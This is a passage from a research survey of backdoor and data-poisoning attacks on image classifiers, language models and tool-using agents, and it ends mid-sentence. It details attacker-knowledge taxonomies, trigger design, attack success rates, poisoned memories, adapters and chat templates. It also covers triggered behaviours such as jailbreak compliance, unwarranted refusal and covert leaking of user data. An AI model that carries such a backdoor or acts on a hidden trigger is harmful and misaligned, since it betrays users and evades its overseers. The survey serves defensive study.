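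The clean-label attacker needs about a tenth as many images as the single-pixel attacker, even though only the single-pixel attacker can set labels. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the triggers differ and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov deliberately used a strong version of the clean-label attack. Still, in this case a good choice of trigger made up for having less access.

The large pattern is an artificial test designed to be easier to learn than any realistic backdoor. On ImageNet, its resistance point was 0.004%, or about 50 images. The share is similar to CIFAR-10's but the number of images is much larger, which is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. The tasks and training settings also differed, so this is weak evidence that share matters more for images.

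The resistant settings lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by between 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points. Raising the resistance point for the large pattern about ninefold lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 74.5%.

In federated learning, malicious participants are much more powerful if they can alter the weights they return as well as their data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov divided CIFAR-10 among 100 participants and assumed that malicious ones could change only their data. Even for the easy test pattern, the resistance point was 4% of participants, and resistant settings raised it to 9%. In the single-round attack that Gao and colleagues describe, one participant who could also alter weights was enough, and attackers who controlled no more than 1% of participants could keep the backdoor from fading, without reducing clean accuracy.

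## How much does the attacker need to know?

An attacker's knowledge of the victim's data and model is separate from the ability to change them. The attacker in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) can change only 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels and nothing else. Yet this attacker has all the training images, can train models on them, and in the experiments uses the same architecture as the victim. The code contributor that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe cannot see the data or the model, but contributes code that affects the whole training process.

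Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker who cannot modify the data, code or weights may still be able to mount a stronger attack if they can read them.

Most papers describe the attacker's knowledge with one of three labels. Roughly, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between, and a white-box attacker knows everything, although papers disagree about what "everything" includes.

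### What there is to know

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, list four things an attacker may know:

- D, the training data
- X, the features, meaning the properties of an input that the model uses, such as an image's pixel values
- f, the learning algorithm, including the kind of model and the loss it minimises
- w, the trained weights

Biggio and Roli write a white-box attacker's knowledge as (D, X, f, w), for the training data, features, learning algorithm and weights, and put a hat on anything the attacker has to approximate. One kind of grey-box attacker knows the features and the algorithm, collects similar data and trains a model on it to estimate the weights, which gives (D̂, X, f, ŵ). An attacker who also has to guess the algorithm has (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). A black-box or "zero-knowledge" attacker has to approximate all four, which gives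 (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ). Biggio and Roli think "zero" overstates the attacker's ignorance, since anyone attacking a classifier of animal photographs knows that its inputs are pixels and that it learned from pictures of animals.

A data contributor often cannot know the weights w, because a network trained from scratch has no final weights until it has trained on the poisoned data. The exception is when the victim takes a published network and trains only the last layer, leaving the other weights as published.

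*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a later survey co-written by Biggio and Roli, uses a different list of what an attacker may know: the training data, the model (including its algorithm and weights) and the test data. Knowing the test data means knowing in advance which inputs the model is meant to get wrong, and some poisoning attacks depend on it. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reports that an attack aimed at one particular image succeeded 92% of the time, but only 7% of the time when that image was flipped left to right. A backdoor attacker doesn't need this knowledge, because the trigger is meant to work on many inputs.

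Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018, *Technical Report*) proposed the FAIL model, which Vassilev and colleagues cite as a way to classify grey-box attacks. The letters stand for features, algorithms, instances (training examples) and leverage. Leverage is the set of features the attacker can modify, so the model covers capability as well as knowledge.

Their experiments with adversarial examples, which alter an input but not the training, suggest that "grey-box" is too broad a label. On handwritten digits, a white-box attack succeeded 80% of the time. Success fell to 3% when the attacker could not see a border three pixels wide. It fell to 10% when the attacker practised on a network with one layer fewer than the victim's, although 99% of the attacks had worked on the practice network. Attackers who test only on their own model can therefore badly overestimate their chances.

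### One attack under ten definitions

Surveys of backdoors also define "white-box" and "black-box" differently. Li and colleagues classify attacks only by whether the attacker knows the training set. Gao and colleagues use the terms when discussing adversarial examples, and mean knowledge of the architecture and weights. For Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the training data, architecture and training settings, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send the model inputs.

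Some definitions also depend on what the attacker can do. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, defines the labels by both access and control. Its black-box attacker has only indirect influence, for example by putting stickers on stop signs in the hope that photographs of them end up in a training set. Its grey-box attacker can poison part of the training data but cannot control the training. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) uses "black-box setting" for attackers who have access to neither the data nor the training process, such as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code contributor.

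*The Eminence in Shadow* defines three levels of knowledge for an attacker who can only poison data. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and the data distribution, a grey-box attacker knows the task and the kind of data but not the exact architecture, and a black-box attacker knows none of these. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risks to machine learning, lists black-box backdoor attacks that use the real training data separately from those that use substitute data.

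*Diversity Matters* (2026) describes an attack that different schemes classify differently. The attacker has the entire clean training set but knows nothing about the victim's architecture, weights or training settings. They use a public pretrained network to choose which images to poison, then add the trigger to those images and change their labels.

| Scheme | What the label depends on | Label for this attack |
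|---|---|---|
| *Diversity Matters* itself | Knowledge of the model and training settings | Black-box |
| Li and colleagues | Knowledge of the training set | White-box |
| Gao and colleagues, extended to backdoors | Knowledge of architecture and weights | Black-box |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Knowledge of the whole system | Grey-box |
| Biggio and Roli | Knowledge of data, features, algorithm and weights | Grey-box |
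| Cinà and colleagues | Knowledge of training data, model and test data | Black-box, as they have no grey-box category |
| Abad and colleagues | Access and control | Grey-box |
| *Deep Learning Backdoors* | Ability to reach the data or training | Not black-box |
| *The Eminence in Shadow* | Knowledge of data and architecture | Grey-box |
| *FRAME* | Knowledge of the model, with the data source stated separately | Black-box, using training data |

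So a reader who compares "black-box" success rates from two papers may be comparing an attacker who has the whole dataset with one who has none of it. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) had already criticized papers for using "black box" inconsistently and urged authors to specify how much access they allow. Biggio and Roli's notation can specify this in a few symbols. The attacker in *Diversity Matters* has (D, X, f̂, ŵ), which doesn't quite match any of the cases Biggio and Roli name, because the data are real.

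### Building an attack on a substitute model

An attacker who does not have the victim's model can design the poison on a substitute, usually called a surrogate. The attack transfers if it also works on the victim's model. Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark to measure this because researchers had tested earlier attacks under such different conditions that the results weren't comparable.

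In one test by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the victim takes a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and trains only a new last layer on 2,500 images from CIFAR-10. The attacker can alter 25 of these images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the white-box version, the attacker designs the poison on the victim's own pretrained network, a ResNet-18. In the black-box version, the researchers tested the same kind of poison on two networks with other architectures and averaged the results. Each figure below comes from 100 trials.

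| Attack | What it targets | Success on the same network | Success on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | One image | 22% | 7% |
| Convex polytope | One image | 33% | 7% |
| Bullseye polytope | One image | 85% | 8.5% |
| Clean-label backdoor | Images with a trigger | 5% | 6.5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Images with a trigger | 10% | 9.5% |

Bullseye polytope worked far better when the attacker knew the network, but it isn't a backdoor attack. The two backdoor attacks did so badly in both versions of the benchmark that the results can't show how much knowing the network would have helped them.

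An easier test, modelled on the one in the original paper, is more informative about the hidden-trigger attack. In that test, the attack succeeded 69% of the time on the architecture the attacker had designed the poison for, and less than 20% of the time on others. This is not surprising, because the attacker alters images until a particular network's inner layers respond to them as they would to images with the trigger, and another network's layers may respond quite differently.

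### Newer attacks depend less on the model

More recent attacks transfer much better. *The Eminence in Shadow* tested its attack at all three of its knowledge levels, poisoning 0.01% of the training set, or about five images for CIFAR-10. On convolutional networks, the older standard design for image recognition, less knowledge lowered ASR by at most four percentage points. The drop was larger on transformers, a newer design, where the attacker's substitute was a convolutional network. In the worst case, a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100, ASR fell from 99.9% to 87.4%.

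Two other studies had similar results. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) trained substitutes with different architectures and training settings from the victim's, and ASR changed by at most 3.28 percentage points. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), the attacker uses a substitute to choose which texts to poison. Three related transformer models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, worked well as substitutes for one another. Using an LSTM, an older kind of language network, as the substitute generally gave lower ASR against them.

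Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, did without a substitute altogether. They reasoned that a network should learn a trigger easily if the trigger stands out from the ways in which natural images vary. They measure this by δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where δ is the trigger and Σ records how pixel values vary together across natural images. Their attacker has no data from which to estimate Σ, and so assumes only that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. With the further restriction that the trigger changes brightness but not colour, the quantity to maximise becomes

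λ · [sum of (gᵢ − gⱼ)² over neighbouring pixels] + β · [sum of gᵢ² over all pixels].

Here gᵢ, between −1 and 1, is the change in brightness at pixel i before scaling, and λ and β are positive constants. Both sums are largest when every pixel is at one extreme and its horizontal and vertical neighbours are at the other, so the best trigger is a fine checkerboard, whatever the values of λ and β.

Yang and colleagues added a faint checkerboard to 20 CIFAR-10 images without changing their labels, and the attack success rate was 95.72%. None of the seven earlier clean-label attacks tested under the same limit on pixel changes exceeded 10.18%, even though those that needed a substitute model had one with the victim's exact architecture. The gap was narrower on a set of larger photographs, where the checkerboard attack reached 83.76% and the best of the seven reached 57.68%.

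This comparison does not isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge, because the attacks also differ in design and the budget of 20 images was very small. Narcissus, one of the seven, had an ASR of 0.53% here, but in *The Eminence in Shadow* it reached 39.1% on the same dataset with about a quarter as many poisoned images. Trigger strength and other settings can evidently matter more than what the attacker knows. The checkerboard attacker still knows that the victim classifies natural images, and needs access to training images from the target class to poison them.

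The victim's architecture still affected the result. With the same 20 poisoned images, ASR ranged from 98.83% on one convolutional network to 35.77% on a small transformer. Poisoning 100 images raised the transformer's ASR to 53.58%. Knowing the architecture would help the attacker decide how many images to poison and how strong to make the trigger, though it would not change the checkerboard.

### Knowing the defence

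Biggio and Roli's four items leave out the victim's defences, but Vassilev and colleagues' white-box category covers adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows which defences the victim uses and plans around them. Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test backdoor defences against such attackers, so published results may overstate how well a defence works.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* tests a label-flipping attacker who has the statistic that the defender uses to find suspicious labels and the defender's own code for calculating it. The attacker can use these to choose which labels to flip, but not to choose the new labels or to retrain the models used to plan the attack. The paper therefore treats the result as a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve.

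Whether an attacker can know the defence also depends on who acts first. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* notes that a white-box scenario implies that the defender has already committed to a method. With poisoned data, the attacker often acts first by supplying the images, and the victim can then decide how to screen them.

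## What does the backdoor make the model do?

An attacker's access and knowledge limit which backdoors are possible but don't determine what the model does when the trigger appears. Someone who contributes training data could make a network label every triggered photograph "frog", or only triggered photographs of birds. Surveys of backdoors in image classifiers sort these effects by the labels involved. Labels aren't much use for models that write text or use tools, so researchers sort those backdoors by behaviour, such as refusing to answer or leaking data.

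### Patterns of wrong labels

Li and colleagues distinguish all-to-one attacks, in which the attacker's label S(y) is the same for every correct label y, from all-to-all attacks, in which S(y) depends on y. The next-digit version of BadNets is an all-to-all attack, where the model classifies a 9 stamped with the trigger as a 0.

The pattern affects which defences work. A defence called Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that makes a model give one particular label, y*, to any image. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write the quantity it minimises as

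‖w‖₁ + L(θ(x′), y*).

Here w is a mask that marks the patch, x′ is the image with the patch added, θ is the model, and L measures how far the model's answer is from y*. An unusually small patch suggests a backdoor. In the next-digit attack, however, no single label fits all the stamped images, so such a search can miss the backdoor.

Gao and colleagues also consider which inputs the trigger works on. In a class-agnostic backdoor, the trigger works on any input, while in a class-specific backdoor it works only on inputs from certain source classes. For example, a sticker might make the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs but have no effect on other signs. Tests of a class-specific backdoor have to use inputs from its source classes. If there are ten equally common classes and the trigger works perfectly on only one, the attack success rate is 100% for that class but 10% for triggered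 images from all ten classes.

Some attacks are untargeted because the attacker can't choose a target label. Gao and colleagues explain that if a user retrains a model containing the Trojaning Attack for a new task, the trigger still lowers the model's accuracy, but the attacker doesn't know the new labels and so can't target one. The architectural backdoor that labelled everyone as Will Smith was untargeted for a similar reason.

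### Switching to another task

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe a backdoor more generally as a second task. The model performs its main task on ordinary inputs and the attacker's task on triggered ones, using the same set of output labels for both. Giving every triggered image the same label is the simplest such task.

In one experiment, researchers joined pairs of handwritten digits and trained a network to read the resulting two-digit numbers. One pattern of pixels made the network add the digits and another made it multiply them, so that 73 became 10 or 21. The network read 96% of ordinary numbers correctly and gave the right sum or product for about 95% of numbers containing either pattern. This is still an all-to-all attack, because the correct label determines the label the attacker wants.

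Their face counter's main task is to decide whether a photograph shows one, two, three, four, or at least five faces. If the attacker turns off a particular pixel, the five labels instead indicate which of four chosen people is in the photograph, or that none of them is. The backdoored network counted faces with 87% accuracy, about the same as before, and identified people with 62% accuracy, compared with 4% for the network without the backdoor. No function S(y) can describe this behaviour, because the number of faces in a photograph does not determine whose they are.

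Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, hid an entire second network in the weights of the first. This is the TrojanNet attack that rearranges weights. A secret key determines how to shuffle the weights in each layer, and training minimises

L = L_public(h) + L_secret(h_π),

where h is the network with its weights in the normal order and h_π is the same network after shuffling. When they trained one network on four image tasks, each with its own ordering of the weights, accuracy on every task was within 0.7 percentage points of a network trained for that task alone.

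Guo, Wu and Weinberger also proved that deciding whether some shuffle would give a low error on a suspected secret task is NP-complete. An efficient method that works in every case is therefore very unlikely to exist, but a secret task may still be easy to detect in a particular network. The network in their experiments stored separate normalisation settings for each key, which they acknowledge would reveal the extra tasks.

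Li and colleagues count TrojanNet as a backdoor attack, although no input activates it. Someone has to rearrange the weights, and the network then performs the secret task on every input. In the TrojanNet paper's scenario, a spy smuggles a company's private model out inside a public one, so the victim is the company, not the person using the public model.

### How the trigger changes the effect

Li and colleagues also classify triggers by properties that are largely independent of the target label. Most attacks use the same trigger on every image, and defences like Neural Cleanse rely on this. An input-specific trigger differs from image to image, so there is no single patch to find. The first attack of this kind used visible triggers and required the attacker to control the training loss, but a later one used invisible triggers and required only poisoned images.

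An invisible trigger helps poisoned images get past a human inspector. Gao and colleagues consider invisible triggers less useful in front of a camera, because changes in angle, distance or light can destroy them. A physical trigger is a real object, such as a pair of glasses, and can be in plain sight. Li and colleagues describe attackers training on rotated and shrunken copies because the trigger must work from different positions.

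A semantic trigger is part of an input's ordinary content, so people can set off the backdoor unknowingly, as with the file-path trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov backdoored a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, making it label 98% of reviews that mention the director Ed Wood as positive. Accuracy on all reviews stayed at 91% because few of them mention him.

The choice of trigger therefore affects who can set off the backdoor and how often. An intruder trying to get past a face recognition lock needs a trigger that other people won't wear, while an attacker who wants to spread an opinion needs one that other people will often supply.

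Phrases that the attacker did not intend as triggers can also activate a semantic backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a backdoor triggered by phrases referring to Joe Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with an ASR of up to 97%.

A backdoor's effect doesn't always coincide with its trigger. Gao and colleagues describe a backdoor in a model that makes a series of decisions. The harmful actions can begin several steps after the trigger appears and continue after it is gone. A test that checks only the model's response to the triggered input would miss them.

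### Behaviours instead of labels

Benchmarks for language models replace the target label with a type of behaviour and a test for recognising it, because a model can comply with a harmful request in many different words. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists seven types. The first, misclassifying the sentiment of a text, is included only for comparison with earlier work. The others are steering the sentiment of open-ended answers, refusing to answer, jailbreaking (complying with harmful requests), producing toxic statements, producing biased statements, and making mistakes in mathematical reasoning.

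Other researchers have added to this list. Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish. Gao and colleagues describe a code-completion model that recommends an old, insecure form of encryption in contexts the attacker chooses. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) object that earlier benchmarks mostly test short, fixed outputs. They added false statements, slanted peer reviews and biased recommendations, such as always suggesting McDonald's when a prompt mentions fast food. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 200 poisoned examples made the attacker's recommendation 96% of the time.

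Models that use tools can cause harm more directly. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes an assistant that collects personal details over many conversations and sends them to the attacker's server when triggered. In its example, the attacker then exposes the real identity of an online performer who appears as an animated character. Feng and colleagues define the attacker's goal separately for each kind of work an agent does. The goal might be to make the agent give a wrong answer, delete a file, buy the wrong item or suddenly stop a self-driving car.

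*BackdoorVLM* (2025) covers models that answer questions about images, and sorts backdoors into five categories. With a text trigger and about 1% of the training data poisoned, one model had the following success rates:

| Triggered behaviour | ASR |
|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 100% |
| Answer normally, then add the attacker's text | 100% |
| Comply with a harmful request | 99.7% |
| Describe the attacker's image instead of the real one | 98.4% |
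| Replace one concept in the answer with another | 73.0% |

These figures depend heavily on the trigger. When a small image patch replaced text as the trigger, the model never refused. It complied with 32.3% of harmful requests when the patch was present and 26.1% when it was absent, so the trigger had little effect.

ToxScreen, a newer benchmark released in July 2026, contains about 800 backdoored language models. Hughes and colleagues combined five kinds of trigger with four behaviours: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, giving negative answers, and being negative about one named person. The easiest behaviour to plant depended on the model. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the strongest backdoors had an ASR of 82% for complying with harmful requests but only 15% for labelling harmful prompts as safe. On one with 1 billion parameters, the rates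 were 38% and 100%.

*PoisonForge* (2026), another recent benchmark, reports an attack success rate (ASR) above 70% on 11 of 12 models when 1% of the data was poisoned, based on each model's most susceptible configuration. The design of the poison, including output length, affected the results more than model size did.

### One method, four behaviours

BackdoorLLM's results allow a comparison of four behaviours planted in the same way. For each behaviour, Li, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on poisoned examples with a single trigger word, in the style of BadNets. The table gives the percentage of responses that showed the planted behaviour.

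| Triggered behaviour | Original model, no trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger (ASR) | Increase with trigger, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's sentiment label | 52.2 | 56.2 | 100.0 | 43.8 |
| Steered sentiment | 0.0 | 3.4 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| Refusal | 0.3 | 2.5 | 94.5 | 92.0 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 21.1 | 35.4 | 87.9 | 52.5 |

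The behaviour with the highest attack success rate (ASR) shows the smallest increase because there are only two sentiment labels, and the model already gave the attacker's label about half the time without the trigger.

ASR comes closest to measuring harm when the backdoor makes the model refuse, since each success is an unanswered question. Even then, users can see that the model has refused and may be able to ask elsewhere. The harm from a wrong label depends on what the label is for. A mislabelled film review is trivial, but a harmful prompt labelled as safe could get past a filter. A single steered answer may do little damage, and ASR does not measure how many people will read such answers or believe them. With harmful requests, a vague reply and usable instructions may each count as one success, although the instructions are much worse.

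ASR also doesn't measure harm that occurs without the trigger. Fine-tuning raised the Llama model's compliance with harmful requests from 21% to 35% even when the trigger was absent, so users who didn't know the trigger could get harmful answers more often. A backdoored version of another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had an ASR of 90%, but this was only a small increase because the original model already complied with 84% of harmful requests.

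A rough estimate of the harm would be

N × (p₁ − p₀) × h,

where N is the number of triggered inputs the model receives, p₁ is ASR, p₀ is how often the original model would behave the same way on those inputs, and h is the average damage from each success. Benchmarks measure p₁ and sometimes p₀. N depends on how common the trigger is, and h depends on where people use the model.

ASR is also difficult to compare between behaviours because each behaviour has its own test. In ToxScreen, a classifier judges whether the model complied with a harmful request, a text match checks for the label "safe", and another language model judges sentiment. For negativity about a named person, Hughes and colleagues count only the answers that discuss that person. If 10 out of 100 answers do so and 9 of those are negative, ASR is 90%. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation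 in LLMs* also uses ASR for different behaviours, namely unsafe advice, refusals, fixed phrases and changed labels.

Even a single attack can have two success rates. BackdoorLLM includes BadChain, which adds a malicious step to a model's mathematical reasoning. On one set of school problems, 82.5% of the smallest Llama-2 model's responses included the malicious step, but only 8.6% gave the exact answer the attacker wanted.

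The behaviour may also affect how hard a backdoor is to remove. Li, Huang and colleagues tested six defences against five poisoning attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The best one, CleanGen, reduced the average ASR for refusal from 84.1% to 0.1%, but left it at 42.2% for harmful requests. Their table of defences gives 96.1% as the average for harmful requests with no defence, but that column repeats the results for sentiment labels. The main experiments give 84.2%, so the other five defences made almost no difference for harmful requests.

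*Shared Latent Structures* reports instead that refusal backdoors are harder to suppress, probably because they overlap with the model's legitimate ability to refuse. It used different removal methods, so neither behaviour seems inherently easier to remove.

### Which security property is violated?

Security teams often classify attacks by the property they violate: availability (people can use the system when they need it), integrity (it works as intended) or privacy (it does not disclose confidential information). Attacks on generative models can also be classified as misuse, which means using a model for purposes its developer has tried to block.

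Vassilev and colleagues' index of attacks lists backdoor poisoning under integrity for predictive models, such as classifiers, and under both integrity and privacy for generative models. The table compares the generative entries with the behaviours described above.

| Triggered behaviour | Property most directly violated | Does the index list backdoor poisoning there? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or gibberish | Availability | No |
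| Bypassed safeguards | Misuse | No |
| Steered opinion | Integrity | Yes |
| Insecure code | Integrity | Yes |
| Leaked data | Privacy | Yes |
| Harmful actions | Integrity | Yes |

The first two behaviours don't fit the index well. Li, Huang and colleagues call triggered refusal a form of denial of service, which is normally an attack on availability. The index lists ordinary data poisoning under availability, and the gibberish backdoor could go there. But the index's only entry under misuse is prompt injection, an attack through the model's input. The face counter doesn't fit either, because it is a predictive model whose backdoor violates privacy.

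These problems arise because the violated property depends on the triggered behaviour, not on how the attacker planted the backdoor. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) gives an example. A chat template is a small program, supplied with a language model, that arranges a conversation into the text the model processes. An attacker can use the template to hide an instruction that takes effect only when the trigger is present. The same method works whether the instruction is to give subtly wrong answers, send out private data or misuse a tool. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) likewise lists leaked data, manipulated outputs and bypassed safeguards as possible results of a backdoor.

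A single behaviour can also violate more than one property. An assistant that secretly sends a user's details to a stranger violates integrity as well as privacy, because it uses its tools in a way the user didn't intend. A model that recommends insecure encryption is giving bad advice, which also becomes a privacy problem if a programmer follows it and somebody intercepts the data.

Sorting backdoors by the security property they violate can help a security team choose protections, such as limits on where an agent may send data. It is less useful for deciding which backdoor to deal with first, since a biased restaurant recommendation and a car that stops suddenly in traffic both violate integrity.

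## How are backdoors in language models and agents classified?

Recent surveys classify backdoor attacks on language models by the stage of the model's development or use at which they happen, because more people usually handle a language model than an image classifier before it is used. A developer trains the model in several rounds, other people publish modified copies and add-ons, and an agent built on it keeps reading new documents and saving notes. Schemes for agents instead classify attacks by where the trigger appears or which part of the agent the attacker has changed.

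### The life of a language model

The survey of fine-tuning by Li, Liu and colleagues covers only part of a model's lifecycle. It mentions the poisoning of pretraining data as background and leaves out attacks that don't change the weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers the stages from data collection to the maintenance of a deployed system, and treats each as a security boundary. It describes the word "poisoning" as too vague on its own, because an attacker might poison pretraining data, retrieved documents, tool descriptions, an agent's memory or even monitoring logs.

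The table below puts the stages in order and gives a published attack for each.

| Stage | Who has access | What they can alter | Published attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Anyone who posts text online | Some of the training text | Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor |
| Instruction tuning | Crowdworkers and contributors to open datasets | Instructions and example answers | Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI), triggered by a topic |
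| Preference training | Annotators and suppliers of comparisons | Which of two answers counts as better | Poisoned preference pairs |
| Task fine-tuning | Data suppliers, or customers of a fine-tuning service | Examples of the task | BadAgent, which poisons records of agents' work |
| Adapters and merging | Anyone who publishes an adapter | A small set of extra weights | LoRATK, which hides a backdoor in a useful adapter |
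| Editing | Anyone who republishes a model | The weights themselves | BadEdit |
| Packaging | Anyone who republishes a model | Files supplied with the weights | Chat-template backdoor |
| Use | Anyone who can write to the agent's sources or memory | Retrieved text, memories and tool results | AgentPoison, which poisons memory |

In VPI, the attacker chooses a topic and an instruction, and the trained model behaves as if every request on that topic included the instruction. Li, Liu and colleagues tested this on three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, poisoning 1% of the instruction data. The attacker's line of code appeared in 64.5% to 71.5% of answers to requests about Python, compared with at most 1.5% of answers to similar requests on other topics.

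Li, Liu and colleagues also tried to make the models negative about Joe Biden. None of the answers was negative, and about 70% were positive. The trigger clearly had an effect, but the attack success rate (ASR) for the intended behaviour was zero. They suspect that the language model they used to write the poisoned examples gave those examples the wrong tone.

Preference training may need even less poisoned data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* cites a study of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one of them marked as better. In that study, poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to produce harmful behaviour, especially with a backdoor. Simple checks for unusual data failed to stop the attack.

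An agent's fine-tuning data often consist of records of earlier tasks, including each step and tool call. When Li, Liu and colleagues repeated the BadAgent attack with half of the records poisoned, all five models they tested gave the malicious command whenever the trigger was present. Two also gave it on every request without the trigger, so the trigger made no difference. With about 17% of the records poisoned, the smallest Llama model had an attack success rate of 90% and no false activations, while the backdoor failed completely in one of the Qwen models.

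The attacker doesn't always have to alter these records directly. Li, Liu and colleagues describe an attack by Boisvert and others that places triggers in the websites and tools an agent uses while a developer is recording its work, so the developer collects the poisoned examples themselves. A customer of a fine-tuning service can also be the attacker, uploading examples without seeing the weights. Halawi and others used such a service to teach GPT-4 a cipher. The model then answered harmful requests written in the cipher but still refused them in plain text.

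Adapters are small sets of extra weights that people share online and often combine. A LoRATK attacker trains a backdoored adapter for one kind of layer and merges it with someone else's useful adapter for another kind, so the two interfere little. In Li, Liu and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused at least 98% of harmful requests before the merge and about 10% afterwards, while its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell by only one percentage point. They report the merged model's refusals only for requests with the trigger, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in refusals depended on it.

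Editing a model's weights may have become a less effective way to insert backdoors. When Li, Liu and colleagues tried BadEdit on three newer models, its attack success rate ranged from 0% to 40%, far below its original results on GPT-2.

Some attacks span more than one stage. Li, Liu and colleagues describe one in which the publisher prepares the weights so that the user's own fine-tuning activates the backdoor, even though the publisher has never seen the user's data. They place this attack in their pre-tuning phase, when the attacker acts, although the backdoor, like a latent backdoor, becomes active only later. They acknowledge that their three phases are not mutually exclusive.

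### Where an agent meets the trigger

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, classify backdoors using a common design called ReAct. A ReAct agent repeats a cycle in which it writes a thought, takes an action and receives an observation, such as a page of search results. Let q be the user's request, aᵢ the thought and action at step i, and oᵢ the observation that follows. Then

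aᵢ ~ π(aᵢ | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁), and oᵢ = O(aᵢ),

where π gives the model's probability for each possible thought and action, and O is the environment. Each step depends on everything before it, so an attacker who poisons the training records has many places to put a trigger or a malicious action. Yang and colleagues distinguish three types:

- **Query attack.** The trigger is in the user's request. When someone asks for sneakers, for example, the agent searches only for Adidas.
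- **Observation attack.** The trigger is in something the environment returns. The agent searches normally, but if Adidas products appear among the results, it chooses one without considering whether others are better.
- **Thought attack.** The agent's steps change but its final answer stays correct. For example, it always uses one particular translation tool, and the translation is fine.

A tester who checks only an agent's final answers will miss a thought attack, even though the agent may be sending every text to a service the attacker chose. As with other semantic triggers, innocent users can also activate the backdoor, for example by shopping for sneakers.

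The scheme combines two criteria, where the trigger is and whether the final answer changes. Query and observation attacks differ in where the trigger is, but a thought attack could have its trigger in either place. Yang and colleagues also assume that the attacker provides training data or trains the model, which excludes an attacker who can only write to the agent's memory.

### Which part of the agent did the attacker enter?

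Feng and colleagues cover that case in BackdoorAgent by dividing an agent's work into planning, memory and tool use. At step t, planning produces a plan pₜ, memory returns stored text mₜ, and a tool returns a result oₜ. The agent adds all of them to its context x, the text it can draw on at the next step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ ∪ {pₜ, mₜ, oₜ}.

A poisoned memory can therefore influence later plans, and a false tool result can influence what the agent looks up next.

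Feng and colleagues tested seven attacks on 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The agents answered questions from retrieved documents, wrote code, used websites or made driving decisions. Two attacks enter through planning (BadChain and BadAgent), three through memory (PoisonedRAG, TrojanRAG and AgentPoison) and two through tools (AdvAgent and DemonAgent). The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) for five families of models.

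| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.6% | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude | 10.4% | 54.8% | 23.1% |
| Gemini | 39.5% | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek | 27.8% | 38.9% | 42.2% |

Memory attacks have the highest average in every family except DeepSeek. Feng and colleagues conclude that an agent's vulnerability depends more on where the attack enters than on the task. The averages support this only weakly, because attacks in the same category can have very different success rates. When GPT-4o mini wrote code, AdvAgent succeeded 86.7% of the time and DemonAgent 3.7%, though both enter through tools.

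The averages also leave out the web tasks. Claude has the lowest average for planning attacks, but BadChain succeeded against it in 97.4% of triggered web tasks. GPT-4o mini shows the opposite pattern, with no attack succeeding more than 9% of the time on the web. Feng and colleagues are also not entirely consistent in how they classify attacks. They list BadChain under planning, but use it as an example of an attack through tools or the environment when they discuss driving. In the driving tasks, it succeeded more than 90% of the time on every open model.

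It is also unclear how long the triggers lasted. Feng and colleagues' abstract gives rates of "trigger persistence" for GPT models, but the three figures are the average success rates in the first row of the table. These show how often a trigger affected the result, not how many steps its influence lasted. Feng and colleagues label the memory attacks "long-term" and most of the others "short-term", but give no number of steps for either.

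### Backdoors outside the weights

Several of these attacks don't change the model's weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* examines one inserted at the packaging stage. Many people download models as GGUF files, which combine the weights with settings and a chat template, a small program that formats a conversation as text for the model. The attacker changes the template in a published file and uploads the new version, which requires no access to the training data or the victim's computer.

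If m is the conversation, T the original template and h the attacker's hidden instruction, the new template T′ works as follows:

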